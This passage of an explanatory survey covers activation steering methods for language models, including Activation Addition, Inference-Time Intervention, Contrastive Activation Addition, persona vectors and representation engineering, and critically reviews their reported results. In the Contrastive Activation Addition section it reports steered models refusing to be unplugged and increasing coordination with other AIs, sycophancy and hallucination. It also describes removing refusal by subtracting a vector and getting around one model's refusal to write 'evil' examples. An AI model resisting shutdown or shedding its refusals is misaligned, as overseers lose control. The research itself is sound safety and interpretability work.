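Adding the vector and inserting an extra word help the model predict wedding sentences about equally, but the extra word makes unrelated sentences noticeably harder to predict. So the vector does something different from inserting a word. The experiment is not a fair comparison with prompting, though, because nobody who wanted text about weddings would write a prompt that way.

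Another control replaced the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector with random numbers, scaled to the same length. At a coefficient of 1, the random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, but the text kept its usual character. So the direction of the edit matters, not just its size. Turner and colleagues argue that steering is better evidence for the linear representation hypothesis than an accurate probe is, because adding the direction changes what the model writes. The argument is reasonable for the directions they tested, but they tested few in detail. For the 2024 revision of the paper, they tried a range of other topics and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the completions were relevant. Relevance rose by roughly 5 to 20% for every topic except art.

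The test for side effects used 29,774 fill-in-the-blank sentences from ConceptNet, a collection of general knowledge. In one, the missing word is "blossom", the part of a flower where you are likely to find a bee. GPT-2-XL ranked the right answers almost exactly as high with the wedding vector as without it. However, each answer is a single token, so the test can't detect damage that builds up over a longer text. It also doesn't cover the toxicity and sentiment vectors, which did make the text worse.

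### Toxicity and sentiment

The August 2023 version does not compare Activation Addition with other ways of controlling text. The October 2024 revision adds two comparisons on newer models, OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion). Both comparisons use a vector for love minus hate.

Turner and colleagues took most of the rival scores from Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, who also used the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT. PREADD contrasts two prompts as well, but does so in the output probabilities instead of the hidden states. At each token, the model runs once on the plain prompt and once with a prefix that encourages some property, such as toxic language. If $d$ is the resulting difference in the log-probability of a token, PREADD uses

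$$\log p(x_t \mid \text{prompt}) + \alpha\, d$$

with $\alpha = -1$ to avoid toxicity and $\alpha = 2$ to produce a sentiment. One variant, PREADD-S, has a fixed prefix. The other, PREADD-D, picks the most similar of 1,000 toxic sentences for each prompt. FUDGE, an older method, adjusts the probabilities with a small classifier trained on labelled text.

For the toxicity test, the models continued 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and an automatic scorer rated the continuations. High perplexity means that a separate language model assigned the text a low probability, a rough sign of poor fluency. Relevance is the similarity between the prompt and its continuation. The table gives each method's scores before and after control, both from the same experiment.

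| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition, OPT | .134 → .112 | 8.9 → 13.8 | .369 → .329 |
| Activation Addition, LLaMA-3 | .114 → .108 | 6.3 → 6.7 | .391 → .365 |
| Instruction in the prompt, OPT | .152 → .200 | 49.9 → 54.3 | .301 → .294 |
| FUDGE, OPT | .152 → .128 | 49.9 → 22.1 | .301 → .329 |
| PREADD-S, OPT | .152 → .134 | 49.9 → 51.7 | .301 → .290 |
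| PREADD-D, OPT | .152 → .122 | 49.9 → 56.6 | .301 → .284 |

Activation Addition has the lowest final toxicity on OPT, and the revision presents this as a win over PREADD-D. But the same OPT model, without any control, started at .134 in one experiment and .152 in the other. Pei and colleagues sampled from the model's full range of possible next tokens, which produces odder text, and this probably explains most of the gap in perplexity. Compared with its own starting point, PREADD-D reduced toxicity by 20% and Activation Addition by 16%. PREADD-D raised perplexity by 13%, and Activation Addition raised it by 55%. Percentages from such different baselines are only roughly comparable, but they give no support to the claim that Activation Addition was the better method. (FUDGE's drop in perplexity is an artefact, because it had to sample from only the 100 most probable tokens.)

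On LLaMA-3, the vector lowered toxicity by only 5%, with little loss of fluency. The reduction was small because the newer model was less toxic to begin with.

In the sentiment test, the models continued 1,000 film reviews from IMDb in each direction, and a classifier judged whether the continuation had the opposite sentiment to the original. The first table is for turning positive reviews negative:

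| Method | Success | Perplexity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition, OPT | .175 → .432 | 9.0 → 24.2 | .430 → .387 |
| Activation Addition, LLaMA-3 | .138 → .268 | 5.8 → 8.6 | .437 → .354 |
| FUDGE, OPT | .168 → .532 | 51.3 → 25.1 | .306 → .311 |
| PREADD-S, OPT | .168 → .631 | 51.3 → 68.4 | .306 → .253 |

And this is for turning negative reviews positive:

| Method | Success | Perplexity | Relevance |
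|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition, OPT | .445 → .564 | 9.4 → 21.0 | .423 → .363 |
| Activation Addition, LLaMA-3 | .417 → .669 | 6.1 → 15.2 | .426 → .275 |
| FUDGE, OPT | .141 → .551 | 49.6 → 22.7 | .294 → .320 |
| PREADD-S, OPT | .141 → .624 | 49.6 → 67.1 | .294 → .258 |

In Turner and colleagues' own figures, FUDGE beats Activation Addition at turning reviews negative, .532 to .432, with almost the same final perplexity. This contradicts their claim that the only method to beat theirs loses much fluency. PREADD raised perplexity by about a third over its own baseline, while Activation Addition on OPT more than doubled it. Turner and colleagues describe PREADD's perplexity as seven times worse than normal because they divided it by the baseline from their own experiment.

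In the other direction, Activation Addition has the highest score, .669 on LLaMA-3, but on OPT it scored .564 and PREADD-S scored .624. The size of the improvement is hard to compare because unsteered OPT succeeded 44.5% of the time in one experiment and 14.1% in the other. The two experiments also used different classifiers and sampling. Activation Addition clearly shifts sentiment, but in the 2024 results it does worse than the best decoding method on the same model. Its relevance on LLaMA-3 also fell from .426 to .275, the largest drop in the tables.

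### How much searching the method needs

The full title of the 2023 paper describes steering "without optimization", though "without gradients" would be more accurate. The title is right in the sense that matters most for computation, because the method needs no gradients or training set and gets a vector from two forward passes. But someone still has to choose the layer, the coefficient and the prompts. Turner and colleagues searched a grid of layers and coefficients, and found their prompt pairs by trial and error. A person or program has to judge the output of each candidate in such a search, and that judgement partly fills the role of target outputs in REMEDI.

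Most of the published pairs took minutes to find, and settings that worked for one vector usually carried over to similar vectors on the same model. Vectors for more abstract properties had to be added at later layers. For example, "Love" worked best at layer 6 and a conspiracy-theory vector at layer 23.

Activation Addition also fails in ways that are hard to predict. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case had little effect. About an hour of searching produced no vector that made GPT-2-XL write in French. A wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 reduced the output to fragments, whereas the anger vector still gave readable sentences at 2,000. Turner and colleagues say they don't understand when a large coefficient does damage. They also tried to add a conditional rule that would make the model shout a special phrase whenever it wrote "goose", but got gibberish.

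The example completions are the best of three, which makes the method look more dependable than it is. One of the best-known vectors subtracts the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In the published completion, visitors go to the Vatican, which is close to Rome, but in the other two they go to Florence and to the French Quarter of New Orleans. Three of the five examples the paper lists for Llama-13B failed: this one, the anger vector, and a vector meant to stop talk of people getting hurt. The wedding vector did transfer well to GPT-J.

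A handful of Eiffel Tower completions is too little evidence that Activation Addition can replace REMEDI's factual edits. Turner and colleagues leave testing it on knowledge-editing benchmarks to future work.

### Compared with fine-tuning and prompting

The main argument for using the method instead of fine-tuning is convenience. Any machine that can run a model can also compute the vector, and a user can test and revise an idea within minutes. An operator can also combine several vectors. Because the weights stay the same, what researchers have learned about the model's internal workings should still apply, whereas fine-tuning can change every weight.

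Turner and colleagues also suggest that activation edits may change some properties that fine-tuning can't. They speculate that weights store skills and other stable patterns, while activations determine which of several possible goals is active at the moment. If so, a vector can bring out an ability the model already has, but they doubt that Activation Addition can teach it a new one. GPT-2-XL was too weak for them to measure any effect on reasoning.

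They argue that a vector can be adjusted more finely than a prompt, because its coefficient can take any value while a word is either included or not. A vector also takes up no space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. They concede that Activation Addition is harder to use than a prompt because users have to search for settings that work. The method also requires access to hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide.

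The paper compared its method with weak prompts. On OPT, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, asking for non-toxic text made the output more toxic. Alexander Turner (the paper's first author) and Kurzeja later ran a harder test at Google DeepMind, using trained steering vectors. On an early version of Gemini 1.5, the vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by more than 10%. On the next version, prompting worked much better and the vectors no longer beat it, so the team ended the project.

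## Averaging many labelled pairs: Inference-Time Intervention and Contrastive Activation Addition

### What averaging removes

Averaging over many pairs helps because the differences unrelated to the intended property vary from pair to pair and mostly cancel. The difference for pair $k$ is

$$d_k = h_k^{+} - h_k^{-} = s + n_k$$

where $s$ is the part that all pairs share and $n_k$ is the rest. The average over $n$ pairs is then

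$$v = s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} n_k$$

If the $n_k$ are independent and average to zero, the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the unrelated part in one pair is three times as long as the shared part and at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between that pair's vector and $s$ (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) is 0.32. Averaging 100 pairs reduces the unrelated part to 0.3 times the length of the shared part and raises the similarity to 0.96.

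Real vectors converge about as quickly. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun computed vectors for 36 behaviours from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs and compared each with the vector from all 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The subsets came from those 500 pairs, so vectors from independent samples would be slightly less similar.

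Averaging also protects the model's other abilities. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, steered two Llama 3 models with a coefficient of 2 and gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. These are the changes relative to the unsteered score:

| Pairs behind the vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 21 | 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
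| Llama 3 8B | −30.7% | −8.9% | −4.8% | +3.2% | +2.1% | +3.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | −60.0% | −31.6% | −17.3% | −9.0% | −13.8% | −8.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the first five pairs, but the effect on the targeted behaviours stopped improving only at around 80 to 100 pairs.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that vectors averaged over more pairs were shorter, but could be used with larger coefficients and steered better. The formula explains why, since the unrelated part makes a vector longer without pushing the output in the intended direction. But averaging can't remove an unrelated difference that every pair shares, because that difference is part of $s$.

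### Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues used averaging to make a model more truthful. Their data came from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions in 38 categories, with an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question. They joined each question to each of its answers, which gave 5,918 pairs labelled true or false.

Li and colleagues edited attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, each of which adds its own contribution to the stream. To find heads whose output reflects truth, they ran LLaMA-7B on the labelled pairs and recorded every head's output $x$ at the last token. They then trained one probe per head on four fifths of the pairs:

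$$p(\text{true}) = \text{sigmoid}(\theta^\top x)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. On the remaining pairs, many probes were no better than chance, while the best, on a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time. Always answering "false" would be right about 56% of the time. The researchers ranked the heads by probe accuracy and chose the top 48 of the model's 1,024.

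For each chosen head, they took the average output on true answers minus the average on false ones, which gives a direction $\theta$. They also measured $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction. While the model writes, each layer's attention step becomes

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_h Q_\ell^h\left(a_\ell^h + \alpha\,\sigma_\ell^h\,\theta_\ell^h\right)$$

where $a_\ell^h$ is the head's normal output and $Q_\ell^h$ maps it into the residual stream. For heads outside the top 48, $\theta$ is zero. The strength $\alpha$ was 15 in the main experiments, so the edit moves each chosen head by 15 standard deviations, a very large shift.

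Li and colleagues also tried shifting along the probe's weights, the direction that best separates true from false. This raised the main TruthfulQA score from 30.5 to only 34.8, compared with 42.3 for the difference in means and 31.2 for a random direction. The result is direct evidence that the best direction for detecting a property can be a poor one to add. A single dataset isn't enough to establish how difference in means compares with a trained vector, which a later benchmark, AxBench, tests more broadly. Choosing heads also mattered, since editing all of them gave only 35.4, even with the strength retuned.

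The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by always replying "I have no comment". Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers. Compared with people who rated answers without knowing which model wrote them, these judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness. The next table shows results for LLaMA-7B, with every method limited to 5% of the questions as training data or examples.

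| Method | True × informative | True | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Solved examples and the intervention | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |

The intervention works better than fine-tuning but worse than a prompt with solved examples, and adding it to that prompt helps only a little. The intervention also barely changes how often the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones (the last column). So with this little data, the method changes what the model writes much more than how it ranks the answers.

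The gains were larger on models already trained to follow instructions. The score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 on Alpaca and from 51.5 to 74.0 on Vicuna. These experiments used each half of TruthfulQA in turn to find the directions and the other half to test them. The abstract describes the Alpaca result as truthfulness, but it is the combined score.

The share of Vicuna's answers that were true rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the share that were informative fell from about 93% to 84%. The edit also made both models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Alpaca's perplexity rose by about 40%, and Vicuna's doubled. Li and colleagues leave the choice of $\alpha$ to the user, who must decide how much helpfulness to give up for truthfulness.

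They also tested the LLaMA-7B directions, without adjustment, on three other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. This suggests that the directions aren't specific to the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, although MMLU's questions have a similar format.

### Mean-centring and in-context vectors

A difference in means needs a set of negative examples, and some properties have no obvious opposite. Nobody knows what the opposite of a fantasy story is. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, subtract the average hidden state on general text instead:

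$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{target}} - \bar{h}_{\text{general}}$$

This works because hidden states share a large offset from zero that is unrelated to any particular text, and subtracting the general average removes it. Without this step, the average states of GPT-2-XL for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all pointed most strongly to the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After the subtraction, the top words for fantasy were "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". Jorgensen and colleagues also used the method to make GPT-J perform six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At the best layer, mean-centring raised average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly through large gains on capitals and translation into French.

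In-context vectors, which Liu and colleagues introduced in November 2023, also come from contrasting examples, but the edit applies to all layers and token positions. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues found in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) that adding the vectors to fewer layers made them weaker. Two sets of examples of the same size could also produce vectors with very different effects. With an alternative format for the examples, the vectors raised the share of positive continuations of negative reviews from 24% to 87%, but the text became very repetitive. The original format gave more fluent text but somewhat weaker steering.

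### Contrastive Activation Addition: the procedure

Panickssery and colleagues returned to a single layer of the residual stream and made the two texts in each pair as similar as possible. Both texts contain the same multiple-choice question. For example, one question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, and offers (A) yes and (B) no. The positive text ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the negative text ends with the other letter. Panickssery and colleagues record the hidden state at the answer letter, the only token that differs between the two texts. The steering vector is the difference between the mean hidden states of the positive and negative texts over all the questions.

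A hidden state at the letter "A" naturally contains information about the letter itself. If "A" is the positive answer in a fraction $q$ of the questions, and the letters contribute $u_A$ and $u_B$, their total contribution to the vector is

$$q\,(u_A - u_B) + (1-q)(u_B - u_A) = (2q-1)(u_A - u_B)$$

This is zero when each letter is the positive answer half the time. A single question could never cancel it.

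The hidden state at a single answer letter can encode a behaviour such as sycophancy, probably because it reflects the argument the model is about to generate. When the researchers fixed the answer and let the model continue, it usually justified the choice. Projecting the hidden states onto two dimensions also supported this, since they always separated by letter but, from about a third of the way through the network, separated by behaviour as well. For refusal, the separation by behaviour appeared suddenly between layers 9 and 10.

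The researchers scaled the vectors for different behaviours to the same length. To steer the model, they multiplied a vector by the steering coefficient and added it at every token position after the user's prompt. Unlike in Activation Addition, the model processes the prompt without any edit, and the vector is added directly at each token of the answer.

The tests used Llama 2 Chat, an open model that its developers had trained for safety with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its responses. Each behaviour had between 290 and 1,000 pairs, mostly from existing questions written for the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 wrote the questions on hallucination and refusal. For each behaviour, the researchers kept 50 further questions for testing.

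The researchers chose the layer by adding the vector at each layer in turn, with coefficients of 1 and −1, and measuring the change on the test questions. The effect was largest at layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Choosing a layer with the same questions used for the final scores can inflate those scores, but probably not by much here, since all the behaviours peaked at similar layers.

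The choice of layer matters more when adding the vector than when computing it. A vector computed at layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, and it had more effect at some earlier layers than at layer 13, but the effect dropped steeply at around layer 17. The researchers suggest that the model has already used the information by then. Vectors computed from the original Llama 2, before chat training, also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15.

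### Seven behaviours, with and without a system prompt

The next table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, for the 13-billion-parameter model with the vector applied at layer 13. A system prompt is an instruction the model receives before the conversation. The positive prompts used a sentence to ask for the behaviour, such as "You always refuse user requests and never reveal any information to the user."

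| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added | Positive prompt | Positive prompt, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | .20 | .22 | .39 | .34 | .54 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | .45 | .57 | .83 | .79 | .93 |
| Hallucination | .42 | .54 | .78 | .52 | .87 |
| Myopic reward (preferring quick rewards) | .44 | .49 | .66 | .81 | .94 |
| Survival instinct | .28 | .35 | .63 | .52 | .78 |
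| Sycophancy | .56 | .63 | .60 | .67 | .63 |
| Refusal | .56 | .78 | .86 | .95 | .92 |

Adding the vector increased six of the seven behaviours, most clearly survival instinct, corrigibility and hallucination. Sycophancy fell from .63 to .60, which contradicts the paper's statement that the method consistently steers every behaviour on these tests. With only 50 questions, the drop could be chance, but there is no sign of the intended increase. Subtracting the vector reduced all seven behaviours. These averages hide variation between inputs, since the same vector can shift the answers to some questions in the wrong direction.

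The name "survival instinct" is misleading, because a high score appears to mean the model accepts being shut down. The positive prompt for this behaviour tells the model it doesn't care about survival, and GPT-4 is told to give a score of 10 for willingness to be turned off. In the published examples, adding the vector makes the model say it won't resist, and subtracting it makes the model refuse to be unplugged.

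The positive prompt alone gave a higher score than the vector alone for myopic reward, sycophancy and refusal, and a lower score for the other four behaviours. Using both gave a higher score than the prompt alone for five behaviours, but a lower one for sycophancy and refusal. Subtracting the vector while using a negative prompt gave a lower score than the negative prompt alone for every behaviour except survival instinct.

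The prompts were short, and at least one didn't work, since telling the model to hallucinate made it hallucinate slightly less. Panickssery and colleagues tried several prompts, and those with solved examples did worse. They acknowledge that better prompts might exist, but argue that their method is more reliable because it doesn't depend on finding one. This argument is only partly convincing, because the method depends instead on having hundreds of suitable questions and searching for a layer and a coefficient.

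### Fine-tuning and free text

Choosing between two letters is very different from ordinary use, so the researchers also removed the answer options and let the 7-billion-parameter model reply freely. They wrote new questions for sycophancy. They instructed GPT-4 to rate how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 10. They also tested versions of the model fine-tuned on the questions that produced the vectors.

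| Behaviour | No edit | Vector added | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Myopic reward | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

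The sycophancy vector failed on multiple-choice questions but worked in free text, while the refusal vector had no effect in free text. A vector's multiple-choice results are therefore a poor guide to its effect on ordinary replies.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect than the vector on five of the seven behaviours, but the paper's main claim is about combining the two. For corrigibility, hallucination and myopic reward, adding the vector to the model fine-tuned towards the behaviour increased that behaviour further, and subtracting the vector from the model fine-tuned against it reduced it further. For the other four, the combination failed in at least one direction.

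The researchers didn't tune the fine-tuning settings. They trained for one pass through the data with one learning rate, and concede that the vector would add less if the fine-tuning were better set up. The model fine-tuned for sycophancy chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the test questions, so it hadn't learned even the task it was trained on. Its score of zero in free text is therefore weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

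Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took 10 minutes on two GPUs, while computing a vector took about 5 minutes on one. The vector therefore needs about a quarter of the compute, but both amounts are trivial for a model of this size. More usefully, one vector works in both directions and at any strength, whereas fine-tuning needed a separate model for each direction.

### What the edit does to other abilities

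Panickssery and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter model on 570 MMLU questions, each cut from four answer options to two. The model gave the correct answer an average probability of .63 without steering and between .57 and .65 with steering, depending on the vector. They conclude that the effect isn't significant.

With two options, however, guessing gives .50, so the unsteered model was only .13 above chance. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score to .57, nearly halving that margin, and subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to .58. For six of the seven behaviours, subtracting the vector lowered the score and adding it left the score within .02 of the original. Refusal was the reverse, and adding its vector lowered the score to .59. The model keeps its knowledge under most of these edits, but the test would have shown any damage more clearly with the usual four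 options and questions the model could answer more confidently.

Larger coefficients made the model's open-ended text visibly worse, so the researchers limited their range. They suggest that editing fewer token positions might allow stronger steering with less damage.

Their free-text questions were also mostly the test questions without the answer options, so they closely resembled the data used to make the vectors. Hao and colleagues used a harder test, with 540 new questions that covered nine behaviours and resembled what users might ask. Vectors made from the multiple-choice data made no obvious difference on these questions.

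### Larger models

The models in the original tests were small, and the effect could weaken as models grow. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, repeated the refusal experiment on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion versions of Llama 2 Chat and concluded that it does. They fitted a curve to the largest effect found at any layer:

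$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

Here $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives effects of about .21, .09 and .08 for the three models, so nearly all the decline occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points. The good fit is therefore no evidence that the effect follows this formula, and the curve can't predict the effect in larger models.

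The experiment also used the same steering strength throughout. Hao and colleagues varied the strength on Llama 3 and found that the 70-billion-parameter model reached the same peak effect as the 8-billion-parameter one but needed stronger steering. Positive steering increased the targeted behaviours at strengths of up to 2 in the smaller model and up to 6 in the larger one. The most plausible explanation for the two studies' results is that larger models need stronger steering, though Llama 2 and refusal may behave differently.

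Hao and colleagues also conclude that larger models resist damage from steering better, because the 70-billion-parameter model's text stayed coherent at higher strengths, but their MMLU results suggest the opposite. At a strength of 2, with vectors from 89 pairs, the larger model's score fell by 8.4% while the smaller one's rose by 3.7%, so a model can evidently lose knowledge while its text stays coherent.

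In all three Llama 2 models, subtracting the refusal vector had more effect than adding it. Ali and colleagues suggest that safety training had already pushed the models close to the maximum level of refusal, so refusal could fall further than it could rise. The original refusal results fit this explanation, with a fall of .22 and a rise of .08.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which apply averaged differences to character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The main change is that the model generates the contrasting answers, so nobody has to write them. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe and adapt the procedure in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. It starts from a description of the trait and instructions to either show or avoid it. The model answers the same questions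 under both kinds of instruction. A second model scores the answers for the trait and for coherence, and the program discards those that score too low. The instructions and these scores supply the labels. The vector is again the difference in means, but each mean covers all the tokens of the remaining answers, whereas Contrastive Activation Addition uses only the answer letter. Twenty questions with five versions of each instruction are enough, which gives 100 answers for each side of the contrast.

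Researchers use the resulting vectors to steer a model, monitor it during fine-tuning, and filter training data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed them at 17 points in the initial training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of that training, and they could still steer the finished chat model. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of initial training, so a vector can work without closely matching the model's final direction for a trait.

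*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), the largest survey of traits so far, tested 53 traits on two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A trait counted as steerable if the unsteered model scored below 70 out of 100 on it and the strongest edit raised the score by at least 10 points. Of the 53 traits, 28 were steerable in Qwen and 18 in gpt-oss. The models already showed most of the others strongly, including all nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented. An edit can't raise a high score much, so the result doesn't show that those traits lack a direction.

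For "evil", gpt-oss refused to write the positive examples, so there was nothing to average. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the same model worked on the original, which suggests the direction existed in the original and only the examples were missing. Contrastive Activation Addition avoids this problem because the researchers supply the answer and the model only reads it.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied similar averaging to whole characters. They had models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They then subtracted the average hidden state over the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour, which gave a direction for how much the model is acting as an assistant. Moving hidden states away from the assistant end made the models more willing to take on other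 identities.

Lu and colleagues also used this direction for activation capping, which measures how far each hidden state lies along the direction and changes it only if it leaves the normal range. Adding a constant vector would instead have altered every reply, including those that needed no correction. Capping reduced harmful replies in conversations where the model had drifted out of its usual character, and did not reduce its capabilities.

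## Finding the direction of a concept in representation engineering

Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering in October 2023. It has two parts, reading and control. Reading measures hidden states along a direction, as activation capping does, and control changes them. Their main hope for reading was that it would reveal lying and similar behaviour that people can't see from the text alone.

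Zou and colleagues contrast their approach with mechanistic interpretability, which builds up an explanation of a network from circuits, small groups of connected neurons or features that perform some operation. Representation engineering instead starts from a concept and looks for a pattern across the whole hidden state. Their two main reasons for this choice are that finding a circuit takes a lot of manual work, and that networks often keep working when researchers remove entire layers, which is hard to explain if behaviour depends on particular circuits. The second reason is weaker than they suggest, since a network could contain several circuits for the same job. Their approach is quicker, but a direction only shows that a concept is present, not how the model computes it.

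### Linear Artificial Tomography

The reading method is Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), named after brain scanning, in which researchers present a stimulus and record the activity it causes. For a concept such as truthfulness, it works as follows:

1. Write a template that asks about the concept. The one for truthfulness begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", then gives a question and an answer, and ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
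2. Fill the template with texts that vary in the concept, such as right and wrong answers. Between 5 and 128 pairs of texts are usually enough.
3. Run the model on each filled template and record the hidden state at the last token. The model is about to state the amount of truthfulness, so this hidden state should contain its assessment.
4. Put the texts into pairs, at random if there are no labels. Subtract one hidden state in each pair from the other, and scale every difference to length 1.
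5. Compute the first principal component of the differences. This is the reading vector, $v$.
6. To read a new text, put it into the same template and record the last hidden state, $h$. The score is the dot product $v^\top h$, which is large when $h$ points in the direction of $v$. (Before this step, the program rescales $h$ in the same way as the data behind $v$.)

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points is most spread out. If one plotted the heights and weights of a thousand people, the points would form a long diagonal cloud, and the first principal component would run along its length. For differences $D_i$ with average $\bar{D}$, it is

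$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i \left(v^\top (D_i - \bar{D})\right)^2$$

Suppose the first entry of a hidden state stands for truth and the second for the length of the text, and four random pairs give the differences (4, 1), (−4, 1), (4, −1) and (−4, −1). The differences average to (0, 0), which gives no direction, because the true text comes first in half the pairs and second in the other half. But the differences vary much more in the first entry than in the second, so the first principal component is (1, 0), the direction for truth.

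LAT can therefore find a direction without labels, whereas a difference in means requires labels for which texts are positive. LAT still needs a few labelled examples to choose the layer and to determine whether $v$ or $-v$ points toward "true", because PCA leaves the sign arbitrary.

PCA also picks the direction in which the data vary most, even if that isn't the direction of the concept. If the texts in the example had differed more in length than in truth, the reading vector would have been (0, 1) and measured length. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs did much worse than average, when the random sample of texts varied in some superficial feature.

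With labels, a difference in means usually detects a concept better than LAT does. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. It measured AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference in means scored 0.942 and LAT scored 0.712. Even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LAT, because *AXBENCH* applied LAT to ordinary responses, without a template that asks about the concept.

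### Concepts and functions

The steps above find the direction of a concept, which in this method is a property of a text the model reads, such as its truthfulness or the riskiness of the events it describes. The method also finds directions for functions, which are things the model does while it writes, such as lying or seeking power. The model has to perform the function for its direction to be found, so the template contains an instruction instead of a question.

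For honesty, one version of the prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one. The same statement follows as the model's response in both versions. The program records a hidden state at every token of the response, because the model should be performing the function whenever it produces a token. Each token then gives one difference between the two versions:

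$$D_i = (-1)^i\,(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-})$$

The factor $(-1)^i$ reverses every other difference. Without it, the differences would all point in roughly the same direction, and PCA would remove what they have in common when it subtracts the average.

For morality, the concept template is a question about how acceptable an action in a scenario is, and the function template is an instruction to act as a highly moral or immoral person. The concept template gives a direction for the model's judgement of other people's actions. Zou and colleagues found that the direction from the function template was better for tracking whether the model itself was inclined to act immorally.

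### How accurate the readings are

The best-known results are for MC1, a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes it as choosing the one true answer from four or five options, so guessing would get 20–25%. Zou and colleagues compared three ways of choosing. Standard scoring picks the answer the model gives the highest probability. A heuristic method prompts the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high", and averages the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. LAT picks the answer with the highest score along the reading vector.

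The reading vectors came from three sources, none of which included TruthfulQA's test questions. The first was 50 science exam questions from the ARC dataset. The second was five examples that LLaMA-2-Chat-13B wrote, and the third was the six sample questions that normally accompany TruthfulQA, to which the same model added false answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the LAT figures are averages over 15 runs.

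| Way of choosing | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | LLaMA-2-Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Heuristic | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| LAT, exam questions | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 |
| LAT, model's own examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 |
| LAT, sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 |

With very few examples, LAT beats standard scoring by a wide margin in all three models. Its advantage over the heuristic is large only for the smallest model. With the exam questions, it does slightly worse than the heuristic on the 13B model, where the results also varied most between runs (a standard deviation of 4.6 points).

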